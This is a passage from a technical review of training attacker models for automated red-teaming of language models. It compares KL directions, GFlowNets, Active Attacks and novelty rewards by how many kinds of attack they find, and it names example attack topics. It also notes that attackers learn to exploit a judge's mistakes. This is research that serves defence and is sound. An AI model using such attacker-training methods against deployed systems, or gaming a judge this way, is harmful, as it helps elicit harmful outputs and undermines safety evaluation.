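On Bird, forward and reverse KL performed almost equally at 16 attempts. The advantage of forward KL was that the model forgot less of the abilities that training did not exercise. A similar gap appeared when the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics. The model averaged 70.4% over seven tests with forward KL and 68.0% with reverse KL, up from 65.4% before training. Training with reverse KL therefore did not always make a model worse over many attempts.

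Besides changing the direction of the divergence, DPH-RL stores only correct answers, applies the divergence term only to questions the model had already mastered, and removes the penalty from all the others. These choices have large effects of their own. When Li, Zhou and colleagues used every question in both sets with the Jensen-Shannon version, success on Bird rose to 76.6% over 16 attempts, above the untrained model, but fell to 57.4% on a single attempt.

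The recipe would not transfer directly to attackers like Tava's, because Tava's untrained attackers succeeded so rarely that the near-perfect set would probably have been empty. A developer could lower the threshold and store every success, but the set would still contain only attacks that the reference model already writes.

### Matching shares within a group

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, return to a divergence from the target distribution, which they define as proportional to exp(r(x)/τ), where τ plays the part of β. There is no reference model in this formula. Because they cannot sample the whole distribution, they compare target and model only on the texts that the model has just written. Their method, distribution-matching policy optimisation or DMPO, works on each group as follows:

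1. It gives each text a target share, exp(r/τ) divided by the sum of the same quantity over the group.
2. It averages the model's log probability over the tokens of each text, exponentiates the result and divides by the sum over the group. This is the model's share.
3. It adds the average squared difference between the two shares to the usual GRPO loss.

DMPO is inspired by forward KL but minimises the squared difference instead. The gradient of forward KL contains the ratio of the two shares, so it can explode.

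Averaging over tokens also hides most of an imbalance between prompts. Suppose a model gives every token of one 100-token prompt a probability of 0.9 and every token of another a probability of 0.8. It writes the first prompt about 130,000 times as often as the second, but their shares in step 2 are 53% and 47%. If the rewards are equal, the target shares are 50% each, so the loss barely penalizes the imbalance.

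Unequal rewards cause a different problem. Li, Li and colleagues state that once the shares match, the model samples texts in proportion to exp(r/τ), but because step 2 uses an average, this holds only for single-token texts. For two 100-token prompts whose rewards differ by 0.1, matching shares at τ = 1 would make the higher-reward prompt about 22,000 times as likely, the same ratio that the standard objective gives with β = 0.01.

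DMPO nonetheless produced better answers than GRPO. The team tested models with 7 billion parameters on ten hard combinatorial problems, such as finding a short route through a set of cities, and scored each valid answer against a conventional solver's. DMPO averaged 43.9% and GRPO 40.1% on problems given as text, and 43.1% and 38.4% on problems given as pictures. On six mathematics tests, DMPO averaged 44.5% and GRPO 42.5%.

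These scores measure answer quality and are weak evidence of how many different answers a model can find. The DMPO model had lower entropy than the GRPO model, which the team interprets as confident reasoning. The cause of the gain is also unclear. Without the GRPO loss, the matching term scored 38.5%, and a Jensen-Shannon version of DMPO scored 38.6%, both close to GRPO's 38.4%. The same comparison lists the full method at 43.9%, but that is its score on the text problems, while GRPO's 38.4% is from the picture problems, so the rows do not seem comparable.

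### When reverse KL does better

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reports a contrary result. In an ablation, the team trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics with either a forward or a reverse KL penalty towards the reference model, and measured success over 16 attempts. Reverse KL led on five of six tests, including MATH500 (84.8% against 75.6%) and the 2024 AIME, a competition for school students (32.2% against 22.3%). Forward KL led on the 2025 AIME (18.9% against 11.8%). When the team centred the penalty by subtracting an average, forward KL also led on MATH500. They suggest that forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful for mathematics.

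Forward KL's advantage should have appeared in the score over many attempts. One likely reason the result differs from DPH-RL's is that DPH-RL trains on answers from the reference model, whereas this ablation estimated forward KL from the trained model's own answers. A token that the model has stopped generating does not appear in those answers, so it adds nothing to the estimate.

In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), forward KL clearly beat reverse KL when used to keep the model close to an adjusted version of its own current probabilities, rather than to the reference model or the target distribution. The purpose was to stop the model from discarding unusual but plausible tokens.

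Some comparisons may not test the divergence they are labeled with. Training code usually estimates a KL penalty from samples and differentiates the estimate automatically. Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that a good estimate of the KL value can have the wrong gradient. All three formulas below estimate KL(q‖ref) from samples of q.

| Estimate | Accuracy of its value | What its average gradient minimises |
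|---|---|---|
| log(q/ref) | unbiased | nothing |
| log(q/ref) + ref/q − 1 | unbiased | KL(ref‖q) |
| ½·[log(q/ref)]² | biased | KL(q‖ref) |

Since ref is fixed, the gradient of log(q/ref) is the gradient of log q. Its average over samples from q is Σ q × gradient of log q, which equals the gradient of Σ q. This is zero because Σ q is always 1, so the penalty only adds noise. The second estimate, which Tava used, as did Bullwinkel and colleagues, therefore gets its whole average gradient from ref/q − 1, a term included only to make the estimate steadier. Tang and Munos found such code in widely used open-source projects.

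Swapping the two penalties can cut a family's share of the optimum by more than nine tenths, as it did for B in the three-family example, so a mistake in the gradient could affect an attacker more than many deliberate changes. Code that differentiates each token's penalty separately introduces another error when texts have more than one token, because it ignores how an early token affects which later tokens the model writes and hence the later penalties. Tang and Munos show that, with the second estimate, such code does not compute the gradient of any standard divergence between distributions over whole texts.

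*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* corrects this omission for reverse KL and compares the result with the usual code, which differentiates the second estimate. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the corrected version scored higher on all six tests. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the usual code scored higher on both AIME tests, at 46.5% against 41.1% on one and 50.9% against 42.2% on the other. Which penalty works better appears to depend on the model as well as the direction of the KL.

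### Sampling harmful text

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code, and the rest from combinatorial puzzles. In all three, a program can check each answer exactly, and one correct answer is usually enough. An attacker, however, is scored by a judge that makes mistakes. If the judge wrongly counted 1% of the failing prompts in the three-family example as successes, those prompts would make up 31% of the filtered model's probability. An attacker trained with forward KL would have to cover them too.

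Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) ran the closest controlled comparison on harmful text in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. They trained models to write toxic stories. The reference model had 33 million parameters and continued the words "Once upon a time, there was a". The target distribution weighted each story's probability under the reference model by a classifier's probability that the story was toxic. They trained one model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that here minimises reverse KL to the target, and another with DPG, which minimises forward KL to the same target.

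They also trained a third sampler using their own method, which builds on sequential Monte Carlo. Sequential Monte Carlo generates many texts in parallel, token by token, copying the promising ones and discarding others along the way. To identify the promising ones, they trained a "twist function" that predicts from an unfinished story how toxic the whole is likely to be. They fitted it with forward KL at every position so that early errors would not eliminate stories that might still turn toxic. The twist function can also steer the reference model directly, one token at a time, which is how they used it in the comparison.

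The task was easy enough that the team could sample exactly from the target distribution. They drew stories from the reference model and kept each one with a probability equal to the classifier's probability that it was toxic. These samples let them estimate the divergence in both directions.

| Training | Reverse KL(q‖p) | Forward KL(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (reverse KL) | 0.98 | 1.32 |
| DPG (forward KL) | 1.09 | 1.12 |
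| Twist function (forward KL) | 1.11 | 1.07 |

Each approach did best on the divergence it minimised, as theory predicts, but the gaps were small. On two other tasks, DPG beat PPO on both forward and reverse KL. The first task was writing one-star reviews, where PPO's results varied widely. The second was filling in the text before a given ending. There, DPG trained on exact samples from the target distribution and reached a forward KL of 4.9, compared with 14.1 for PPO. Good samples may therefore matter more than the direction of the divergence.

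The toxicity scores do not show whether the models left out any kind of story. Even with a forward KL of 1.12, a model could write a kind of story that makes up 10% of the target distribution only about once in two million stories, provided it got the proportions of everything else right. The target distribution was also much less peaked than an attacker's usually is, and the models wrote the toxic text themselves, whereas an attacker has to find prompts that make another model write it.

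*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for forward KL. The method trains a model to produce a rare behaviour more often, then reweights its outputs to estimate how likely the behaviour was originally. A forward-KL penalty on texts from the original model performed poorly and did not stop the trained model from concentrating on a few versions of the behaviour. Texts from the original model would seldom contain a rare behaviour, so they would provide little information about its variety. When the penalty instead compared the models' next-token probabilities on the trained model's own texts, the direction of the KL made little difference, with estimates at 98% of the reference value for reverse KL and 94% for forward KL.

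*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses a forward-KL sampler for defence, to find undesirable outputs and then train the main model to be less likely to produce them. In small experiments, this balanced average performance and avoiding undesirable outputs better than other reinforcement learning methods did, but the methods differed in their whole training procedure as well as the divergence.

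### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of red-teaming attackers that differ only in their divergence. Such an experiment would keep the reference model, the tested model, the judge and β the same, which would also keep the target distribution the same. It would then train one group of attackers with reverse KL, another with forward KL and others with values of α in between, giving each the same number of queries to the tested model. The reverse-KL group would need a correct gradient.

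Exact samples would be practical to collect if the tested model were fairly weak. In the three-family example, a million prompts from the reference model would contain about 22,000 successes, including about 200 from family C. The researchers could use some of these successes to measure both KL divergences, as Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues did, and use others to train an additional attacker on exact samples. If only that attacker covered the rare families, the problem would be in estimating forward KL.

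The comparison should hold the success rate constant, because an attacker can look more varied simply by failing more. Dymetman gives a formula for the β at which the target distribution has a chosen success rate s, when the reference model succeeds with probability a:

1/β = log[s/(1 − s)] + log[(1 − a)/a]

For a reference model that succeeds 2.2% of the time and a desired rate of 95%, β is about 0.15. Not all the trained attackers would reach that rate, so the researchers would also have to compare training checkpoints. At equal success rates, they could count the known attack families each attacker finds in, say, 10,000 prompts, and repeat the runs with several random seeds. They could also train a group of attackers with reverse KL and a different target distribution, as MARA does, to test whether changing the divergence or the target recovers more of the missing families.

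## Do attackers that sample in proportion to reward find more kinds of failure?

Every forward-KL method needs a substitute for samples from the target distribution, but a generative flow network (GFlowNet) can be trained toward the same distribution without one. A GFlowNet builds an object in steps, such as a text one token at a time, and is trained to make the probability of each finished object proportional to a reward. Lee and colleagues introduced the method to red-teaming, and two later teams report large gains over their version.

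### Trajectory balance

Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, compare a GFlowNet to water running through pipes. All the water enters at the empty text and divides at every choice of the next token, and the amount that reaches each finished text should equal its reward. If Z is the total amount of water, a text with reward R(x) has probability R(x)/Z. The training loss is the squared error on a logarithmic scale:

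L(x) = (log[Z·q(x)/R(x)])²

Z is unknown, so the algorithm learns it along with the attacker. If the loss is zero for every text, q(x) equals R(x)/Z. Molecules and graphs need an extra term in the loss because several sequences of steps can build the same object, but text doesn't need it because only one sequence of tokens leads to a given text.

Sampling in proportion to reward does not flatten the distribution of attacks by itself. R(x) can be any positive number, so a developer can set it to ref(x)·exp(r(x)/β). The attacker then has the same target distribution as under the standard objective, and the three attack families A, B and C still appear in the ratio 100:10:1 if they earn equal rewards.

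The resemblance to the standard objective goes further. Write f(x) for log[Z·q(x)/R(x)]. The slope of the loss for one prompt is

2·f(x) × slope of log q(x)

Averaging over the attacker's own prompts multiplies each term by q(x), and q(x) times the slope of log q(x) is the slope of q(x). The average is therefore

2·Σ f(x) × slope of q(x)

Now f(x) differs from log[q(x)/p(x)] only by a constant, which is the error in the estimate of log Z. A constant adds nothing, because the slopes of q(x) sum to zero. What remains is

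2·Σ log[q(x)/p(x)] × slope of q(x) = 2 × slope of KL(q‖p)

*GFlowNets and Variational Inference* (Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues, 2022) proves that when the attacker trains on its own prompts, the average trajectory balance gradient equals the reverse-KL gradient up to a factor of two. The learned normalizing constant Z does not change the average gradient, but it reduces noise in the same way as subtracting a running average from each prompt's score.

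Switching to trajectory balance therefore does not protect an attacker from mode collapse if it trains only on its own prompts. If GFlowNet attackers produce more varied prompts, the cause must be training on prompts from other sources, a different target distribution or more stable training.

### Prompts from other sources

The equivalence holds only for on-policy training. The loss can use prompts from any source, without importance weights, and its minimum stays at q = p as long as the source gives every prompt nonzero probability.

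Contact forms make up half of the phone-number attacker's target distribution, but the attacker writes them only 0.01% of the time, so reverse KL pushes their score up with a strength of only 0.0009. Forward KL would push with a strength of 0.5. If a store of earlier prompts supplies enough forms to fill half of a batch, and Z is correct, trajectory balance pushes with a strength of 4.3, after halving to put it on the same scale.

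However, the store must already contain a form. One way to find some is to sample at a higher temperature, which makes the attacker's unlikely choices more likely. If a single token decides between a form and a direct request, a temperature of 2 raises the share of forms from 0.01% to about 1%, or about 15 in a batch of 1,536.

Whitammer and colleagues compared training with and without such prompts on a problem small enough to check exactly. The model had to learn a distribution over the roughly 29,000 possible networks of cause and effect among five variables.

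| Training | Jensen-Shannon divergence from the true distribution |
|---|---|
| Trajectory balance, off-policy | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance, on-policy | 0.28 |
| Reverse KL, on-policy | 0.31 |
| Reverse KL, off-policy with importance weights | 0.66 |

The two on-policy methods performed about equally, as the proof predicts. Off-policy prompts made trajectory balance far more accurate, but they made reverse KL worse because its importance weights added so much noise.

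Comparisons like this depend on how well the researchers implemented the KL methods. *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets* (da Silva, de Souza da Silva and Mesquita, 2024) argues that noisy, biased gradient estimates may explain why KL methods had looked worse. With less noisy estimates, minimising a divergence directly often converged faster than the usual GFlowNet losses.

A store of old prompts can also narrow a model. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* reports that language models trained as GFlowNets remain prone to mode collapse, which it attributes to unrepresentative stored examples and a weak training signal for the first tokens of a text. Tava saw a similar collapse onto a few openings in attackers trained with GRPO, where most late attacks began with the same four words.

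The squared error is also only one possible choice. Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, derive a matching loss for every f-divergence. With Δ for log[q(x)/p(x)], the losses for the α-divergences are

L_α(Δ) = [exp((α − 1)Δ) − (α − 1)Δ − 1] / (α − 1)²

As α approaches 1, the loss becomes Δ²/2, which is ordinary trajectory balance. At α = 0, it is exp(−Δ) + Δ − 1, and its on-policy gradient is the same as that of forward KL. All of these losses keep the same minimum when the prompts come from a source other than the current attacker.

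The attacker in the earlier example writes prompts from family B 0.075% of the time, while the target distribution gives B 9%. Training raises the probability of each B prompt in the batch with a strength of 4.8 under ordinary trajectory balance and 119 at α = 0. The strength at α = 0 is the same as in α-DPG, where Kruszewski and colleagues had to cap it.

In a grid with four separate peaks, Fawkes and Hartford's losses with α at 0 or 0.5 found all four sooner than ordinary trajectory balance, while training with α = 2 stayed at the first peak it found. In molecule design, training was stable only with α much closer to 1. Setting α to 0.75 gave more varied molecules than ordinary trajectory balance, and raising it from 0.75 to 1.2 during training gave the best balance of variety and quality. Kruszewski and colleagues had suggested a similar schedule. Fawkes and Hartford also tested their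 losses on images and mathematics, but not on red-teaming.

### Lee and colleagues' two stages

Lee and colleagues train an attacker with trajectory balance, drawing each prompt with equal chance from a store of earlier prompts or from the current attacker, often at an altered temperature. Their reward is

R(x) = exp(average of log c / β) · ref(x)^(1/γ)

where c is the judge's probability that a reply is toxic and γ controls the influence of the reference model. This target distribution differs from the standard one. Because it averages the logarithm of the judge's score, a single bad reply costs a prompt a great deal. Suppose the judge gives nine replies in ten a score of 1 and the tenth a score of 0.01. With β at 0.1, the prompt loses 99% of its probability relative to one that always succeeds, whereas under the standard formula it would lose 63%.

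The reference model's term creates even larger differences. Lee and colleagues give the example of two grammatical prompts with nearly identical toxicity rewards, a short request for a plan to disrupt a pharmacy and a longer request about payment fraud. Their values of log ref(x)^(1/γ) are −26 and −83, so a perfectly trained attacker would write the first more than 10²⁴ times as often as the second. Lowering β gives toxicity more weight but encourages prompts that exploit flaws in the judge. In practice, the attacker wrote either varied prompts that mostly failed or successful prompts with little variety, depending on β.

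The second stage is meant to remove this sensitivity. During the first stage, the algorithm saves every prompt whose toxicity and fluency both exceed set thresholds. It then fits the original attacker to the saved prompts by forward KL. Each saved prompt counts equally, so the pharmacy prompt has no advantage over the fraud prompt if both pass. GX-Chen and colleagues' MARA has a similar effect because it equalises the probabilities of all outputs above a threshold.

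In the main test, attackers trained against Gemma-2b-it, a small chat model from Google, and 1,024 of their prompts were then tried on ten other models. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, optimised the standard objective. The table gives success rates averaged over five runs.

| Attacker | Gemma-2b-it | Worst of ten other models | Best of ten other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown five example attacks | 18.3% | 7.7% | 27.3% |
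| REINFORCE | 98.45% | 0% | 90.8% |
| PPO with a bonus for novelty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 11.6% | 4.5% | 43.6% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.16% | 22.9% | 77.2% |

The REINFORCE attacker scored zero on nine of the ten models other than Gemma, succeeding only on Mistral. It wrote almost the same prompt every time, so its success rate on a new model depended on whether that prompt worked there. These results are weak evidence of how many attack families the GFlowNet found, because an attacker with a single prompt that worked on every model would have scored close to 100% on all of them.

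After the first stage alone, the GFlowNet did worse on Gemma than an untrained attacker given five examples. The second stage, a forward-KL fit, raised its success rate from 11.6% to 85.16%. In a separate experiment against Llama-2-7b-chat, the first stage took almost 42 hours and the second about two.

The first stage was still useful for collecting attacks. Against Llama-2-7b-chat it saved 9,021 prompts, while PPO with the novelty bonus saved none, so the second stage had no prompts to use. But PPO is a weak baseline here. A better control would be to collect successful attacks from an untrained attacker, as Perez and colleagues did, which would show how much of the result depends on trajectory balance.

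Lee and colleagues also retrained a separate copy of Gemma to refuse each attacker's prompts. The copy trained on the two-stage GFlowNet's prompts resisted the other reinforcement learning attackers best, and none of the other copies could resist the GFlowNet. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) has since applied the method to other models and data, and trained an attacker that writes in Turkish.

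### Repairing the tested model between rounds

Even two-stage GFlowNet attackers can settle on one subject. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, show examples from one that kept asking, in various wordings, how to find out where somebody lives. Their remedy is to change the tested model during training:

1. Train the attacker with trajectory balance for a fixed number of steps, saving successful prompts.
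2. Retrain the tested model to refuse everything saved so far.
3. Reset the attacker to the reference model, empty its store of prompts and start again.
4. After the last round, fit the original attacker to the successful prompts from all rounds.

Retraining changes the target distribution because attacks that no longer work stop earning a reward. The table shows this effect for the three attack families, assuming that rewards are equal, β is 0.1 and each repair affects only the family it targets.

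| Families already repaired | A | B | C | Failing prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 9.0% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| A | – | 89.1% | 8.9% | 2.0% |
| A and B | – | – | 81.5% | 18.5% |

C rises from 0.9% to 81.5% without any change to the divergence or β. Resetting the attacker also matters, because an attacker that has concentrated on A may write B and C even less often than the reference model does. In Tava's experiments, the tested model was repeatedly retrained but the attacker was never reset, and hardening the tested model delayed the attacker's narrowing by only about six iterations.

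Yun and colleagues used five rounds and gave every reinforcement learning method the same number of reward queries. They then retrained four tested models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on each method's prompts and attacked the retrained models with every method. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the four models and three runs. The GFlowNet in the table includes Lee and colleagues' second stage.

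| Tested models retrained on prompts from | REINFORCE attacks | PPO with novelty bonus | GFlowNet | Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.2% | 81.5% | 96.6% | 88.8% |
| REINFORCE | 0.0% | 17.0% | 37.2% | 55.0% |
| PPO with novelty bonus | 13.4% | 0.0% | 39.2% | 48.5% |
| GFlowNet | 6.6% | 16.4% | 2.1% | 28.1% |
| Active Attacks | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Testing each attacker against a model trained on another attacker's prompts is better evidence of coverage than a success rate, because an attacker can score well only by finding weaknesses that the training did not fix. A model trained on GFlowNet prompts resisted most REINFORCE attacks, but more than a third of GFlowNet attacks succeeded against a model trained on REINFORCE prompts. By the same test, Active Attacks covered much more than the GFlowNet.

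The paper's best-known comparison comes from the smallest model tested, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. After the model was retrained on the GFlowNet's prompts, 31.28% of Active Attacks' prompts succeeded against it, but after it was retrained on Active Attacks' prompts, only 0.07% of the GFlowNet's prompts did. Yun and colleagues describe this as a more than 400-fold gain. But each of the three runs used 1,024 prompts, so 0.07% is about two prompts in total. One more success would cut the ratio by about a third, and one fewer would double it. The 31.28% also has a standard deviation of 25.5 percentage points across runs.

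Runs varied this much partly because a narrow attacker's prompts tend to succeed or fail together. On one tested model, the defence trained on GFlowNet prompts stopped 66.67% of the PPO attacks, with a standard deviation of 47.14. Three runs would give these figures if the defence stopped every attack in two of them and none in the third.

Models retrained with Active Attacks resisted an average of 99.71% of attacks across the study's six sets, compared with 91.00% for models retrained with the GFlowNet. The attacks in two of the sets came from attackers that didn't use reinforcement learning, and they failed about 98% of the time even against models with no retraining. Another set came from Active Attacks itself, and leaving out only that set narrows the difference to 99.7% against 94.8%.

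Active Attacks' advantage over the GFlowNet carried over to larger models, though not to all of them. Yun and colleagues retrained nine other models on prompts found against the 1.5-billion-parameter model. After retraining on Active Attacks' prompts, Qwen2.5-14B resisted 98% of attacks. With the GFlowNet's prompts it resisted only 62%, less than the 76% it resisted with prompts from an untrained attacker. For Llama-3.1-8B, retraining on the GFlowNet's prompts worked as well as retraining on Active Attacks'.

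Active Attacks added about 6% to the training time and also strengthened REINFORCE and PPO attackers, so repairing the tested model seems to help whichever loss trains the attacker. The repairs could also teach the model to refuse too much. Its scores on six general tests barely changed, but those tests cover knowledge and reasoning, and none measures how often it refuses harmless requests that look like attacks.

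### Replacing the reference model's term

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, attribute mode collapse in GFlowNet attackers to unstable training. They change three parts of the method.

First, they remove Z by comparing prompts in pairs:

L(x, y) = (log[q(x)/q(y)] − log[R(x)/R(y)])²

The new loss compares two prompts, and Z cancels because it would appear in both halves of the comparison. Removing Z could matter most for off-policy training. An error in Z averages out over the attacker's own prompts, but when a batch includes stored prompts, the error can push the probability of every prompt in the batch up or down together. When both prompts come from the current attacker, the average gradient is again a multiple of the reverse-KL gradient. The new loss may be more stable, but in principle it does not cover more modes.

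Second, training ignores pairs whose rewards are almost equal, since noise in the tested model's replies or the judge's scores could explain the difference. Third, a fluency filter replaces the reference model's term in R(x). The filter averages the log probabilities of a prompt's seven least likely tokens under the reference model and penalises the prompt if the average is too low. The reward for a prompt that passes depends only on how well it attacks.

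In the main experiment, the attacker and the tested model each had 1.5 billion parameters. Kwon and colleagues sampled 1,024 prompts from each attacker, grouped the successful ones with similar meanings, and counted each group as one distinct attack.

| Attacker | Success rate | Distinct attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.70% | 3 |
| GFlowNet | 93.75% | 17.67 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.55% | 134 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.36% | 75.33 |

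The first three attackers succeeded about equally often, so the number of failed prompts cannot explain the difference in variety. Jailbreak-R1 is a larger attacker that its developers trained with GRPO against other models. Kwon and colleagues did not retrain it against this model, which may explain its low success rate, but nearly all of its successful attacks were distinct.

An ablation separates the effect of the new loss from that of the new target distribution. The table gives the number of distinct attacks.

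| What keeps prompts fluent | Trajectory balance | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplying the reward by ref(x) | 14 | 20 |
| Minimum probability for the whole prompt | 65 | 78 |
| Filter on the seven least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

Replacing the reference model's term with the filter, without changing the loss, raised the count from 14 to 67. Changing the loss as well raised it to 108. When the loss was changed first, the count rose from 14 to 20, and the filter then raised it to 108. The filter accounts for most of the gain in either order.

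This fits GX-Chen and colleagues' argument that the target distribution can be the main cause of narrow output. With the filter, the reference model no longer makes some successful prompts more likely than others. Lee and colleagues' two prompts, whose probabilities had differed by a factor of 10²⁴, would be nearly equally likely if both passed the filter. As with MARA, an attack family with few possible wordings could still be rare.

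Comparing prompts in pairs is not essential either. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the learned Z with the mean or median over each batch, they found 106 and 110 distinct attacks, compared with 108 for the pairwise loss. Ignoring pairs with similar rewards raised the pairwise loss's count to 121, but that gain may be chance, since the full method's count had a standard deviation of 13 across three runs.

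The broader attacker, Stable-GFlowNet, again did better in cross-attacks. It succeeded with 22.53% of its prompts against a model retrained on the GFlowNet's attacks, while the GFlowNet succeeded with 0.03% against a model retrained on Stable-GFlowNet's. When both attacked Llama-3.2-3B, which neither had trained on, the GFlowNet had a higher average success rate (32% against 15%), but its successes included only about 6 distinct attacks, compared with 52 for Stable-GFlowNet.

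Kwon and colleagues describe their GFlowNet baseline as trajectory balance with a store of earlier prompts. They do not mention Lee and colleagues' second stage, which also removes the reference model's preferences among saved prompts. The gap between 17.67 and 134 might be smaller against the complete method. Lee and colleagues also found that changing β alone could move a first-stage attacker from varied prompts that failed to repetitive prompts that succeeded, so a comparison at one setting does not show the best either method could do.

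The store of earlier prompts also adds variety, largely independently of the loss. Kwon and colleagues, following Lee and colleagues, add a prompt to the store only if it differs enough in meaning from those already there. Four of the twelve prompts in each training batch come from this store, so the attacker keeps training on prompts selected for diversity.

### Distinct attacks and distinct failures

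The public summary of *Stable-GFlowNet* reports that the method found roughly seven times as many distinct types of successful attack as the previous best method. The ratio depends on how the researchers group prompts. It was about 4.5 and 6 under two other groupings, though Stable-GFlowNet led under every grouping.

A group of similar prompts is closer to an attack family than to a failure mode. The judge's hazard categories are a better guide to failure modes, although they are broad. Stable-GFlowNet's attacks covered seven of these categories and the GFlowNet's covered four. Jailbreak-R1's also covered seven, despite its low success rate. Violent crime was the most common category for every attacker, and none produced attacks in the sexual crimes category. Kwon and colleagues suspect that the judge classified some sexual-crime attacks as violent crime.

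Active Attacks found prompts in six of eleven categories, while each earlier method's examples all fell into a single category. Some of its successful attacks are doubtful. One asked for the standard treatment for tetanus, and the judge counted the medical answer as harmful specialised advice. Another asked whether it is wrong to dislike someone of a different race. An attacker that explores more widely will also find more of the judge's mistakes, and the category count includes them.

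All three teams relied mainly on versions of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, for their results on safety-trained models. Kwon and colleagues rescored their attacks with a different classifier, ShieldGemma, and still found 107 distinct attacks for Stable-GFlowNet and 15 for the GFlowNet. This makes it less likely that their attacker had merely learned the quirks of one classifier. Yun and colleagues trained attackers with a second classifier, and Active Attacks again had the higher success rate, 87.35% against 82.03%. However, they report the same success rate and standard deviation for Active Attacks with the first classifier, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

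The models were also small. The GFlowNet attackers had at most about 3 billion parameters, compared with 14 billion for Tava's attackers, and they trained against models with at most 8 billion. In one test, 65% of the prompts that Lee and colleagues' attacker had learned against Llama-2-7b-chat also worked on GPT-4o, a much stronger model. This does not show that the attacker would remain varied if it trained against a stronger model. Working attacks would be rarer there, and Lee and colleagues' first stage already struggled when successes were rare.

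## Can novelty rewards or fixed categories restore coverage?

Most of Stable-GFlowNet's extra variety came from changing which prompts get a high reward, and a developer can do that without a GFlowNet. Some teams keep ordinary reinforcement learning and add a reward for prompts unlike the attacker's earlier ones. Others fix a list of categories in advance and require an attack for each.

### A target distribution that moves

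Suppose a developer adds a novelty bonus N(x), with weight λ, to the usual reward. The distribution that maximises the objective at that moment is

p(x) = ref(x)·exp([r(x) + λ·N(x)]/β) / Z

Training still minimises the reverse KL to p, but N(x) depends on what the attacker has already written, so every new batch changes p.

In the three-family example, suppose every family earns a reward of 1, with β = 0.1 and λ = 1. Suppose also that a prompt's novelty N is the negative of its family's share of the history, so N is −0.5 for a family that makes up half of it. Failing prompts resemble nothing in the history, so their N is 0.

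| History so far | A | B | C | Failing prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 89.9% | 9.0% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| All A | 0.04% | 89.1% | 8.9% | 2.0% |
| Half A, half B | 34% | 3% | 51% | 11% |
| 47% A, 29% B, 13% C, 11% failing | 47% | 29% | 13% | 11% |

Once the history contains only A, the target distribution is almost what it would be if the developer had repaired A in the tested model. An attacker that always matched the current target would end up in the last row, where the history and the target agree. C's share there is 13%, up from 0.9%, but one prompt in nine is now unsuccessful, because unsuccessful prompts can also be novel.

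The example settles only because it has three families and a bonus that distinguishes each one. Real prompts vary endlessly, so the target distribution can keep moving throughout training. The attacker may produce a narrow range of prompts at every point in training, even though the run as a whole covers a broad range. In that case, the store of past prompts is more valuable than the final attacker.

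### Curiosity-driven red-teaming

The best-known novelty reward comes from Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*. They point out that nothing in the standard objective directs an attacker to new prompts. Even an attacker that stays random can keep circulating among a few prompts it has already tried. They add three terms to the objective:

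- an entropy bonus;
- a penalty for sharing word sequences with earlier prompts;
- a penalty for being close in meaning to earlier prompts, measured by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, the vectors that represent meaning.

"Earlier prompts" means every prompt since training began. The attacker was GPT-2, with only 137 million parameters. Against two small instruction-following models, the new terms increased both the variety of the prompts and the number of toxic replies. In a second task, continuing film reviews, they increased variety and left the success rate about the same. Hong and colleagues scored all the prompts written during training, so their results describe the whole run, not the final attacker.

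Simpler remedies were less effective. A larger β gave more variety but fewer toxic replies, and no tested value achieved both variety and toxicity. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 helped less than the novelty terms did. The entropy bonus alone slightly increased variety of meaning and left variety of wording unchanged. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found entropy disappointing, because their bonus produced new pretexts within the same kind of scenario.

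The attacker found 196 prompts that the judge counted as successes against Llama-2-7b-chat, a safety-trained model that had given no toxic replies in its developer's own test. But the four examples in the body of the paper are all polite replies that a question makes no sense. One reply, that college football is not a real activity, received a toxicity probability of 51% from the judge. Another, that language models cannot become doctors, received 94%. These replies are strange but hardly toxic, so some of the 196 are probably the judge's mistakes. An attacker rewarded for novelty has an incentive to find such mistakes as well as real failures.

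Hong and colleagues also warn that developers must tune the weights of the novelty terms, or novelty will dominate the reward. That may be partly why the novelty-driven attacker in Lee and colleagues' comparison never succeeded.

### Novelty that stops responding

Comparing each prompt with the whole history makes the reward favor one direction at any moment. If every embedding has length one, a prompt's average similarity to the history equals its dot product with the mean of all past embeddings, so the reward is highest in the direction away from that mean. When Zhao and colleagues plotted the embeddings of successive prompts, the curiosity-driven runs did extend mainly in one direction.

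They also prove that repetition lowers the reward less and less as the history grows. After t prompts, writing a near-copy of the last one lowers the novelty score by at most about 2/(t + 1). Suppose the history holds 10,000 prompts, and the attacker finds an outlier whose average similarity to them is 0.10. After the attacker repeats the outlier a hundred times, the average has risen only to 0.11, so it can still receive almost the full bonus for the same prompt.

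DiveR-CT compares each prompt with only its 16 nearest neighbours among earlier prompts. After a prompt has been repeated 16 times, all 16 neighbours are copies of it and the novelty bonus is close to its minimum.

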